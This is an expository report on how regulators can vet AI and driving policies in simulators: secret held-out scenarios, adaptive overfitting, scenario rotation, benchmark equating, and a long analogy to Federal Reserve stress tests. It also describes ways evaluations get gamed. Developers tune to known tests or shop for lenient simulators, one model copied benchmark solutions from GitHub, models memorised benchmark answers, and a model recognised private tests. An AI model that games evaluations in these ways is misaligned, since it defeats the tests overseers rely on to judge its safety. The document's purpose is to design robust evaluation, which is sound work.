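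Discounting the extremes makes sense for a premium, because setting it too high and setting it too low both do harm, but it would be dangerous when approving AI policies. If only one of six simulators included a hazard, that simulator would probably give the worst score, and its score would get a weight of only 5%. Florida's procedure for choosing the models is a better precedent than its weights. A commission decides which models are acceptable, and a consultant combines their results by a published formula, so an insurer can't lower its premium by picking a favourable model.

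### Investigating a disagreement

An independent tester with access to both simulation and real equipment is better placed to investigate a rejection than the policy's developer, who has an interest in blaming the simulator, or the simulator's maker, who has an interest in defending it. Liu and colleagues present their driving assessment as this kind of third-party test. They used both a simulator and the physical track at the University of Michigan.

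The investigator should first repeat the runs to rule out random variation and then check that the simulators are running the same test. Because the simulated cars in the MultiSim study handled differently, Sorokin and colleagues recommend specifying the vehicle's characteristics in each scenario. They also noticed that when a road segment shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn, one driving system sometimes moved into the left lane in BeamNG, but it stayed in its lane in Donkey. Testing a real car on such a road could show which simulator was right.

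Finding the root cause of a disagreement usually requires the simulator's code, so Sorokin and colleagues left root causes out of their study. They point out, though, that their search can also deliberately look for disagreements. Other software can then summarise the conditions under which these occur. A regulator that relies on commercial simulators would need the right to inspect them, or at least to require the supplier to explain a disputed result.

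Some disagreements reflect the policy more than the simulators. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict disagreements, and those it predicted lay between the roads on which the car passed and those on which it failed. A small difference between simulators is enough to change the result there. A policy with many such scenarios may be operating close to its limits, which is worth knowing even if neither simulator has an error.

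### Shopping for a lenient simulator

If developers can choose their own simulator, they have a reason to choose one that their policy passes. In the example, a developer who tries all three and submits the best result gets a dangerous policy approved 48.8% of the time. Rejecting a policy only when all three simulators flag it gives the same rate, because one pass is enough in both cases. With ten simulators to choose from, the rate would be 89%. Simulator companies would also face pressure to be lenient if developers were their main customers.

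The regulator can prevent this by naming the simulators before testing starts and requiring developers to submit every result. It also has to count repeated submissions. Suppose a developer submits a dangerous policy ten times with small changes, and each version has an independent chance of passing. The chance of at least one approval is 7.7% if a version has to pass all three simulators and 67% if it only has to pass a majority.

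The betting method offers some protection even if developers choose the simulators. A lenient simulator can't make the interval exclude the true failure rate more than 5% of the time, because only real trials count as evidence. A developer could still cheat by leaving out real trials that went badly or running the trials in easy conditions, so someone else should choose the conditions and record the results.

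## Keeping some test scenarios secret

A developer who knows every scenario in a test can tune a policy to those scenarios without making it safer in others. To prevent this, the tester can publish the simulator with some practice scenarios and keep others, called held-out scenarios, secret. If a policy passes 99% of the practice scenarios but only 80% of equally hard held-out ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice set.

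### Who writes and runs the secret scenarios

The people who choose the held-out scenarios shouldn't work for any of the developers. They can write cases by hand to target a suspected weakness, but the share of these a policy fails is weak evidence of how often it would fail in ordinary use. It is often better to draw cases at random from a published distribution, such as the real cut-ins collected for the Michigan tests. Developers then know what kinds of situation to expect, but not the exact cases.

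The tester also has to run the policy, because sending the scenarios to the developer would reveal them. In the diabetes consortium, the Jaeb Center ran the virtual trials this way. Scenarios for language-model agents are harder to keep secret because the agents often run on the developer's servers, which receive the text of each scenario the first time the tester uses it. The tester then needs either a copy of the model or an enforceable promise that the developer won't store or read the test traffic.

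The tester then has to decide how much to tell the developer. Reporting only a pass or fail protects the scenarios best, but it doesn't help the developer fix an unsafe policy or challenge a mistaken rejection. A full replay of each failure helps with both but reveals those scenarios.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a policy runs in n held-out scenarios, drawn independently and at random, and never fails. If its failure rate in the simulator were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

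p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n clean runs, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Getting below 1% takes 300 clean runs, and getting below 0.01% takes 30,000. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

This limit applies only to the simulator and to the distribution the scenarios came from. It also holds only if the held-out scenarios had no influence on the policy, which is true of a developer's first submission but may not be true of the tenth.

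### How reported scores leak information

Even if no scenarios leak, repeated attempts weaken the evidence, because each gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. For ten attempts, each on fresh scenarios, the tester can correct for this by using a limit of 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

A bigger problem, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting, arises when developers use each result to decide what to submit next. For example, a test might have 1,000 held-out scenarios in which the policy must swerve left or right, and nothing it observes indicates which is correct. Any rule will be right about half of the time. A developer submits 100 arbitrary rules and gets an exact score for each, then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined rule will score about 60% on the held-out scenarios and 50% on new ones, because each score revealed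 a little about the right answers even though the developer never saw a scenario.

The tester can work out the worst case by counting the replies a developer might receive. The table shows the 95% upper limit on the failure rate of a policy that eventually passes all 3,000 held-out scenarios.

| What the developer learns after each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
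| Whether the policy had any failures | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| The exact number of failures | 0.10% | 2.5% | 23% |

In the first row, every reply before the final one is "fail", so the replies can't help the developer choose between policies. In the second row, each reply can take 3,001 different values, so the tenth policy could be any of 3,001⁹ candidates, and the limit has to allow for all of them. If the tester also reveals which scenarios the policy failed, one reply can raise the limit from 0.1% to 50%. These figures show what the tester can guarantee rather than what will usually happen, because real developers would rarely exploit the replies this efficiently.

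### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a way to run a leaderboard without leaking much. The tester reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the swerving example, a step of 5 percentage points would usually defeat the developer, because an arbitrary rule rarely scores above 55%. With almost no new scores, there would be little to combine. If a developer makes k submissions and the step is well chosen, the error in the best reported score is at most a constant times:

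(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Extra submissions therefore do little harm, but the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of scenarios. Cutting it to a tenth takes roughly 1,000 times as many scenarios, compared with 100 times for a single ordinary test. The Ladder suits competitions, where everyone wants to know the best score, but a regulator with a fixed threshold can just report pass or fail.

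*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that gives developers more feedback. For each submission, the tester compares the policy's average score on the public scenarios with its average on the held-out ones. If the two are close, the developer gets only the public average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out scenarios. If they are further apart, the developer gets the held-out average with random noise added. After a limited number of these noisy replies, the tester needs new held-out scenarios.

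To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated data in which no prediction rule could be more than 50% accurate. An analyst repeatedly consulted 10,000 held-out records to choose 500 variables for a rule. The rule appeared to be 63% accurate with an ordinary held-out set, but close to 50% accurate with the reusable holdout. The method assumes that the public and held-out scenarios come from the same distribution. If the held-out ones are deliberately harder, a policy's average scores on the two sets will differ even if nobody has tuned it, and the allowance will run out quickly.

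### Hidden cases in driving and agent benchmarks

The CARLA Autonomous Driving Leaderboard tests driving software on secret routes in a public simulator. Developers practise on public routes and submit their software for the organisers to run. They get back an overall score and the rates of particular errors, such as collisions with pedestrians. This feedback helps them improve their software, but it reveals much more about the secret routes than a pass or fail would.

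*SWE-bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tests coding agents on tasks from three groups of software projects. One group is public, one is held out for later checks on overfitting, and one consists of companies' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. Memorisation may explain part of that difference, but the private code may also be harder to work with. A gap between public and secret scores is clear evidence of tuning to the public cases only if the tester assigned cases to the two sets at random.

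In practice, adaptive overfitting has often been milder than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed, which suggests the new images were harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in 120 public competitions. But the ImageNet test had 50,000 images, while a simulator may have only a few dozen scenarios of each kind. The competitions also measured average accuracy, whereas a safety test may depend on a handful of failures.

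### One regulator's models for every large bank

US bank regulators have argued for more than a decade about how much of their stress tests to keep secret. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how every large bank would fare in a severe recession, and the result affects how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. This is similar to vetting AI policies in a shared simulator, but the dispute is evidence only by analogy because the Fed tests banks' portfolios.

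US bank stress tests began in 2009. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, described that round as the first time US regulators had tested the largest banks at the same time. The current system uses 21 component models to project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) applied to 32 banks, unemployment peaks at 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. Banks whose capital ratios fall further in the test have to hold larger buffers.

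The Fed uses its own models partly so that it can compare banks consistently. Its policy statement (Federal Register, 2019) cites studies in which banks' own models gave materially different losses for the same portfolios, so relying on those models could have led to different requirements for banks with similar risks. The Fed also promised not to tell any bank anything about the test that it hadn't told the public.

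For years, the Fed published its stress-test scenarios but kept the details of its models secret. It released each scenario by 15 February but tested the loans and other assets that banks held on the previous 31 December, so banks learned the scenario too late to adjust most of the portfolio. The Fed described its models in general terms and from 2019 listed their most important variables, but it didn't publish enough for a bank to reproduce its own result.

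In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, defended this secrecy by warning of a "model monoculture" that would be "susceptible to a single, common failure", according to American Banker's *Bernanke Defends Confidentiality of Stress Test Calculations*. Banks that knew the Fed's models would have a reason to copy them instead of developing their own. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a Risk.net opinion piece, recalls a similar argument from 2011 by Bill Dudley, then president of the New York Fed. He compared explaining the test fully to a parent solving each of a child's homework problems and never finding out whether the child can do them alone.

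Along with secrecy, banks' own tests provided part of the protection. The rules originally required every bank with more than $10 billion in assets to run them. After reforms that took effect around 2020, only the eight most systemically important banks still had to run them every year, and most others no longer had to run them at all. The danger of a monoculture may therefore have grown before the Fed published its models.

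Some critics thought the monoculture already existed. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, argued that the tests expose the whole financial system to weaknesses in the Fed's models. Secrecy can stop banks from copying a flawed model, but the Fed still uses that model to set every bank's capital requirement.

### The case for publishing the models

In December 2024 the Fed announced plans to make its stress tests more transparent. Later that month, groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued for more transparency and a say in the rules, according to newmoney's *Fed*. They based their case on due process, since US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The Fed's models and scenarios help determine how much capital a bank needs, so arguably they should be treated as rules too.

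Accuracy is another argument for publishing the models, since outsiders can't correct an equation they haven't seen. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, cites a study by Paul Kupiec in which six mainstream statistical models gave widely different estimates of how many banks would run short of capital. If reasonable modelling choices matter that much, a bank has good grounds for wanting to see which ones the Fed made. But Kupiec's result is also a reason not to rely on one model, published or secret. Til Schuermann, an early architect of the tests, argues this in *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models* and recommends giving banks' own projections a role.

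The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It would also invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The Fed expected academics, analysts and banks to suggest improvements. It also expected banks to plan better, because they could work out how much extra capital a new line of business would require.

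The proposal moved the date of the tested portfolio from 31 December to 30 September to leave time for comments. If the draft scenarios come out after that date, a bank still can't rearrange the tested portfolio to suit them, but it can rearrange it to suit the models, which change more slowly.

### Barr's warning about gaming

Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the proposal, predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. Suppose that two kinds of loan would each lose 10% in a recession, but the Fed's model projects a loss of only 6% for the second. A bank that moves $50 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected losses by $2 billion without becoming any safer. If many banks do this, they will all hold too much of the same asset, which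 Barr lists as a separate danger to financial stability.

He also expects banks to make their balance sheets look safer around the test date and to buy temporary protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. In his version of the "model monoculture," banks will manage their portfolios to suit the Fed's models and invest less in understanding their own risks.

Public comments could also bias the models. Barr calls this a one-way ratchet, in which banks object to whatever raises their capital requirements and ignore places where the models are too lenient. The same could easily happen with a simulator for AI policies, because developers would be quick to report an error that made their policy fail but would have little reason to report one that helped it pass. Public review might therefore remove errors that cause false rejections faster than errors that cause false approvals.

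Barr calculated that the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. That increase comes from making the models less conservative, not from publishing them. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset most of it, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He also noted that, in its proposal, the Fed acknowledged more gaming but didn't estimate how much.

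A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, answered the gaming argument by saying that examiners would monitor changes in banks' portfolios and make sure banks held enough capital. Monitoring could catch a sudden shift into one asset, but a gradual shift would be harder to distinguish from ordinary business. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr preferred to separate the stress test from capital requirements. Banks would then gain less from a flattering result, but the test would also have less force.

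### The final rule

In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could revise its models in response to comments before using them to set new buffers. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Maxine Waters and Elizabeth Warren, objected in April that unpredictability was a key feature of the tests, because real shocks are unpredictable too. Bank groups had welcomed the plan, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional Democrats accuse Fed of ‘gutting’ stress tests* (2026).

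The unpredictability that Waters and Warren defend is useful when it comes from the scenario, because a bank can prepare by being cautious about many kinds of risk. It is less useful when it comes from an unexplained change in a model.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board adopted the changes by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models.

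Banks with large trading portfolios will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever loss is larger, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. If a bank bought protection that cut its loss in the first shock from $10 billion to $4 billion but still lost $9 billion in the second, the Fed would count the $9 billion. The second shock therefore makes it harder for a bank to lower its counted loss by preparing for one particular event. But the Fed calculates both losses with the same models, so a position whose risk those models underestimate could look safe in both shocks.

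From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total. Averaging alone would halve typical swings if results varied independently from year to year. But when a bank suddenly takes more risk, its first averaged result will reflect only half of the effect. Averaging would be a poor rule for AI policies, because an update can suddenly make a policy dangerous, and the old version's good score is little evidence that the new one is safe.

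Nobody has yet observed how banks behave under the final rule, so the dispute provides arguments about secrecy but no measurement of its benefits. Its lessons for AI also depend on what the tester keeps secret. The Fed mostly hid its models and published its scenarios, while a tester of AI policies can publish the simulator and hide the scenarios. Outsiders could then look for errors in the simulator, and developers couldn't tune their policies to particular scenarios. But Barr's main worry would remain, because developers could still exploit the simulator's errors.

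### Faults that every secret scenario shares

Held-out scenarios can show that a developer has tuned a policy to the known tests, but they can't expose a fault in the physics or in the simulated behaviour of other people if every scenario shares it. Suppose a driving simulator can't represent ice, 1% of real cut-ins happen on ice, and a policy crashes in half of those. The policy completes 30,000 held-out scenarios without a crash, so the tester is 95% confident that it crashes in less than 0.01% of simulated cut-ins. It crashes in at least 0.5% of real cut-ins, which is 50 times that limit. Completing 300,000 secret scenarios without a crash would lower the limit to 0.001%, but the real crash rate would still be at least 0.5%.

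If the simulator misrepresents a share q of real situations and is accurate in the rest, the most the tester can guarantee is:

real failure rate ≤ 3/n + q

If q is 1%, no number of secret scenarios can bring this limit below 1%, and q can't be estimated from scenarios drawn from the simulator. For example, virtual patients in the first version of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator had low glucose less often than real patients did, and secret virtual patients generated in the same way would have had the same fault. Secrecy also doesn't hide a simulator's general style, and GPT-5.2 recognised private tests as easily as public ones.

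The bank tests have a similar gap. According to Barr, they leave out contagion, the extra losses that would spread between large banks if several came under stress at once. The Fed would miss those losses even if it kept every scenario secret. A 2017 working paper from the Office of Financial Research, described in *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, also suggests that extra scenarios can add little when they run through the same models. Across the tested banks, loan-loss rates in the milder scenario had an almost perfect linear relationship with those in the severe one. This may be partly because the two scenarios were similar recessions of different depth.

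A tester can make secrecy more useful by withholding a whole simulator rather than only some scenarios. Developers would train and practise in a public simulator, and the tester would rerun the policy in the secret one, which would have separately built physics and traffic. A policy that exploited an error in the public simulator would probably do worse in the secret one, unless both had the same error. The tester would have to report few results from the secret simulator, because developers could use them to gradually tune their policies to it too.

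## Replacing the test scenarios on a schedule

Every result a developer receives reveals a little about the secret test scenarios, so even well-guarded ones become less useful over time. The tester can replace them at regular intervals, which is called rotation.

Suppose a regulator vets driving policies on 1,000 scenarios and renews the set every year. It replaces the scenarios that developers have seen or used most with the same number of new ones, and can publish the old ones for practice. It keeps a small share of the scenarios, say 200, from one year to the next so that it can compare the two versions. It also re-tests the policies it has already approved, because a policy tuned to the old set may fail the new one.

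### Running reference policies on both versions

The new set of scenarios will usually be a bit harder or easier than the old one. To measure the difference, the regulator can run an unchanged policy, called a reference policy, on both. If the reference policy scores 90 on the old set and 84 on the new one, the new set is about six points harder for that policy.

Exam boards can also give the same students both papers. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, explains that this doubles the testing time, and that the order of the papers has to vary because students get tired or improve with practice. A policy doesn't tire, and the tester can reset it between runs.

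But the six-point difference may not apply to other policies. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 AI models and 38 tests on one scale, using models that had taken several of the tests. They assume that:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps scores between 0 and 1. If α is the same for both sets, a change that lowers one policy's score from 90% to 84% would lower another's from 50% to 37%, and a third's from 99% to only 98.3%. If α differs too, the tester needs at least two reference policies at different capability levels, and more to check that the formula fits.

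Policies also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images. Using a Claude model to measure the difficulty of a new set with more coding would therefore make the set look easier than it is.

Revisions to test sets have moved scores in both directions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new set would have looked much easier if GPT-5 had been the only reference, and much harder if that version of GPT-4 had been. Some of the movement is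 noise, since most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The best-fitting line was:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

On this line, a pass mark of 80 on the old version corresponds to 85.3 on the new one. But one agent scored over 7 points above the line, and the two weakest scored lower on the new version than on the old one. The revision mostly repaired hard tasks, which makes little difference to the scores of agents that rarely solve them.

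A reference policy tuned to the old set would also mislead the regulator. If four of its 90 points came from tuning, the new set is only two points harder, and a regulator that allowed for the full six-point drop would give every new policy four points it hadn't earned. Good reference policies come from developers who never had access to results from the old set. The regulator also needs to keep working copies of these policies. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

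### Linking through common scenarios

When the old policies are gone, the tester can still compare their results with those of new policies by using the scenarios that both versions of the test share to estimate how much the difficulty changed. In Kolen's example, one group of students averages 72 on a 100-question exam, and another averages 77 on a new version. The first group gets 65% of the 20 shared questions right, and the second gets 75%. The second group is 10 points better on identical questions but only 5 points ahead overall, so the new version seems to be about 5 points harder.

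Kolen warns that this is a big simplification and that a proper method could even lead to the opposite conclusion. Moses (2025) notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that the method relies on assumptions about how each group would have done on the version it didn't take.

The common questions also need the same mix of scenarios as the whole test. To adapt another of Kolen's examples, suppose policy A passes 70% of night scenarios and 80% of daytime ones, while policy B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 75%. But if three quarters of the common questions are set at night, A scores 72.5% on them and B scores 77.5%. The tester would wrongly conclude that B is better and misjudge the new version's difficulty by five points.

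Developers have also had longest to tune their policies to the core. If this year's policies do better on it only because of tuning, the new set will look harder than it is and the regulator will be too lenient. Replacing part of the core at each rotation limits this error. Kolen also recommends using two sets of common questions, each shared with a different earlier version, so that each can be used to check the other.

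Rare failures are hard to link. If two policies each fail 1% of scenarios, the difference between their measured failure rates on a core of 200 scenarios has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the failure rate itself. Linking is therefore more useful for a measure such as time in range than for crashes.

Kolen stresses that such adjustments correct for difficulty but can't correct for a change in content. If the new set is harder because it includes black ice, which the old one left out, lowering the pass mark by six points would excuse the failures the new scenarios were meant to reveal. The regulator should adjust only for accidental differences between sets built to the same specification, and set a separate limit for the new hazard.

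### How quickly fixed tests lose their value

A fixed test can become outdated within two years, as the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI released this set of 500 software-repair tasks in August 2024 and had stopped reporting scores on it by February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), all three models tested for memorisation could reproduce some of the solutions or task descriptions. The best score had reached 80.9%, but many of the remaining failures were caused by the benchmark itself. Of 138 tasks that one OpenAI model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws.

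OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Eight months later, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they had repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained, so the test could no longer rank the leading systems. The repairs account for part of that score.

Tests can also become unreliable even if their answers never leak. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and 12 of those tasks had changed after release because they depended on outside software or websites. A simulated office that uses live software could have the same problem.

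Age alone is a weak guide to when a test needs replacing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and judged 29 to be saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the test data private also made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

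Saturation matters less for safety vetting than for ranking. If every policy passes a braking test because every policy brakes properly, the test is still worth running on each update. Dan and colleagues recommend keeping their nearly solved set for this purpose.

### What renewed benchmarks show

SWE-rebench (2026) tests coding agents on recent problems and flags results that include tasks older than the model. Its February 2026 round had 57 problems, and the best model solved 65.3% of them. That is below the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but the newer problems may be harder.

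SWE-rebench also shows how hard it is to compare rounds. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% in January and 57.4% in February, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5% and overtook it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5% in February. The organisers also changed the test procedure in February, removing an 80-step limit and giving agents more information on some tasks, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the new problems contributed to these changes.

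Small rounds make scores noisier. A score near 60% has a standard error of about 6.5 points on 57 problems and 4.7 points on 110, just from the choice of problems. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the benchmark has since replaced its small monthly updates with larger batches, starting with 110 tasks for March to May 2026.

### Euro NCAP's three-year cycle

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses a much longer interval. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that its largest revision since 2009 would take effect in 2026 and that it would update its test protocols every three years. Car makers know the dates well ahead. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* lists revisions for 2026, 2029 and 2032.

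Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification Sponsorship Testing and Retesting Protocol*, a car with a valid rating gets a new assessment after a protocol change only if its manufacturer sponsors one. Cars rated under different rules can therefore be on sale together, and a five-star rating from 2025 doesn't mean the same as one from 2026. The first two cars tested under the 2026 rules both got five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, but two cars are too few to show how much harder the top rating has become to earn.

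Keeping old results without re-testing is acceptable for a rating, because buyers can check its date. But a regulator's approval allows a driving policy to operate, and passengers rarely know which version of a test the policy passed. A regulator that copied Euro NCAP's schedule would still need its own rule for re-testing policies it had already approved.

### Choosing the interval

Leakage and tuning favour short cycles, while the cost of new scenarios and re-testing favours long ones. As a rough model, let K be the cost of one rotation. Suppose that the yearly harm from an ageing test set starts at zero after each rotation and then grows by h every year. With T years between rotations, the average yearly cost is K/T + hT/2, which is lowest when:

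T = √(2K/h)

If a rotation costs $2 million and the harm grows by $1 million a year, the best interval is two years. If developers' tuning made the harm grow four times as fast, the best interval would be one year. The regulator can only guess at the growth rate h, but the interval depends on the square root of h, so an error in that guess has a smaller effect on the interval.

New scenarios can take a lot of work to produce even when there are many candidates. *SWE-MERA* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that can collect about 10,000 possible coding tasks, of which 728 were available for use. Dan and colleagues needed 404 hours of engineers' time to review 200 suspect tasks.

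Developers also need time to prepare for a new standard, and frequent changes obscure trends. METR's revision cut its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A researcher who compared old scores with new ones would have confused the effect of the revision with real progress.

The regulator could announce regular replacement dates but reserve the right to replace scenarios early if they leak. It could also replace a quarter of the set each year, so that each scenario lasts four years and consecutive versions share three quarters of their scenarios. Announced dates give developers a reason to submit a policy tuned to the old set just before that set expires, which is another argument for re-testing approved policies.

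Re-testing has its own errors, however. Suppose the regulator allows at most 10 failures in 1,000 scenarios. A policy with a true failure rate of 1.5% has about a 12% chance of passing once, but only a 1.4% chance of passing twice on entirely new sets. A policy with a true rate of 0.8% should pass, but it has an 18% chance of failing each time and a 64% chance of failing at least once in five rotations. If a policy fails narrowly, the regulator should therefore run a larger test before withdrawing its approval.

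### New scenarios and new engines

New scenarios, like secret ones, can't expose a hazard that is missing from the simulator's engine, which includes its physics and its models of other people. Updating the engine can add the missing hazard, but it can also change the verdict on an unchanged policy.

The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro changed verdicts in both directions. In 44 runs, the old grading software had failed agents because it could not apply its tests to a file that they had also edited. After the repair, no runs failed for that reason. But one model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had solved. When the testers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of them, so almost a third of those successes had depended on this flaw in the test environment.

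If the engine and the scenarios change together, the tester should run some policies in all four combinations. METR did this when it moved to new testing software. For OpenAI's o3, the estimated time horizons in minutes were:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes in the old software and 41 minutes in the new. Comparing only the first and last results would put the increase at 25 minutes, because that comparison also includes the effect of changing the software. All four estimates have wide confidence intervals, so a regulator would need more runs or more policies to reliably separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software.

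If a policy passes in the old engine but fails the same scenarios in the new one, it may still be safe, because the new engine may have errors of its own. The regulator should check the disputed behaviour against real data, and keep the old engine so it can repeat the comparison. If the new engine is right, the earlier approval was a mistake. For example, an insulin policy approved in the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator might fail in the 2013 version, in which insulin acts more strongly at low glucose. Withdrawing it at once could send patients back to a more dangerous treatment, so the regulator might lower the policy's maximum dose while the developer repairs it.

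## Searching for errors in the simulator itself

A regulator can repair a simulator only after someone has found its errors. Testers usually look for scenarios in which the policy fails and assume that the simulator is right.

Suppose a simulator runs a driving policy through 10,000 scenarios and reports 100 crashes. On real roads, the car would crash in 80 of those 100 scenarios, and also in 50 of the 9,900 that looked safe. An engineer who investigates every reported crash will find the 20 false alarms but none of the 50 missed crashes, which are the errors that lead to false approvals. Testing 100 randomly chosen safe-looking scenarios on a track would reveal at least one missed crash only about 40% of the time.

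To do better, the tester needs a way to pick out suspicious cases and a reference that can show whether the simulator is wrong.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What decides who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a policy only to score well | The simulator and its scoring rule | High-scoring runs that look wrong | An expert, then a real trial |
| Search for disagreement | One policy and two simulators | Scenarios where the results differ most | A real test or recorded data |
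| Replay real events | Recorded starting states and actions | Gaps between predicted and real outcomes | The recording |
| Check physical laws | Runs in which a quantity should stay constant or a mirror image should match | Violations, such as momentum from nowhere | The law |
| Test the code automatically | Thousands of altered inputs | Software crashes and inconsistent results | A law or the software's specification |
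| Pay outsiders | The simulator and a published reward | Reports of faults that others can reproduce | The regulator, using the evidence submitted |

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, the method researchers used on the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, searches for the most likely way a policy can fail. At each step, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's acceleration. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the algorithm's reward at each step:

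- 0 if the policy has failed
- −∞ if the run ends without a failure
- log P(disturbance) otherwise

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most likely failure. If one crash requires two disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and another requires a single sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the search ranks the first higher. *Adaptive Stress Testing* explains that likelihood matters because an improbable crash reveals little about the policy. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment.

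Errors in the simulator carry over into the search results. If the simulator leaves out ice, no sequence of disturbances will produce a crash on ice. If it understates how often pedestrians stop halfway across the road, the search will rank crashes of that kind as less likely than they are. A physics fault that throws the car into a wall may need no unusual disturbance, so the search could report it as the most likely failure.

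To address the false alarms, Koren and colleagues search in a simple, fast simulator, then use each failure as a starting point for a search in a detailed one. If the second search repeatedly finds no similar failure, they discard the case. In three tests with a car and a pedestrian, this took 6% to 44% as many steps in the detailed simulator as searching there from scratch. But the second search has no starting point for a hazard that causes no failure in the simple simulator.

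Searches for policy failures sometimes expose simulator faults by accident. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that tests driving software by repeatedly altering scenarios, a technique called fuzzing. The tool found 34 bugs, three of them in the CARLA simulator. In the first, a car turning left drifted wide and hit a building. The recorded commands showed that the driving software, Autoware, had kept steering further left, but CARLA had not applied the commands properly. In the second, a map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane. In the third, results were sometimes inconsistent. CARLA's developers acknowledged the first and third.

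All three were found because they caused a car to crash, get stuck or break a traffic rule. If CARLA had instead made the car turn more sharply than a real one could, the car would have stayed on the road and the tool would have reported nothing.

### Policies that exploit physics faults

A more direct method is to train a policy for the highest possible score, whether or not it is useful, and then watch how it gets that score. Any developer who picks the top scorer from many candidates is doing a weaker version of this search, usually without examining how that policy got its score.

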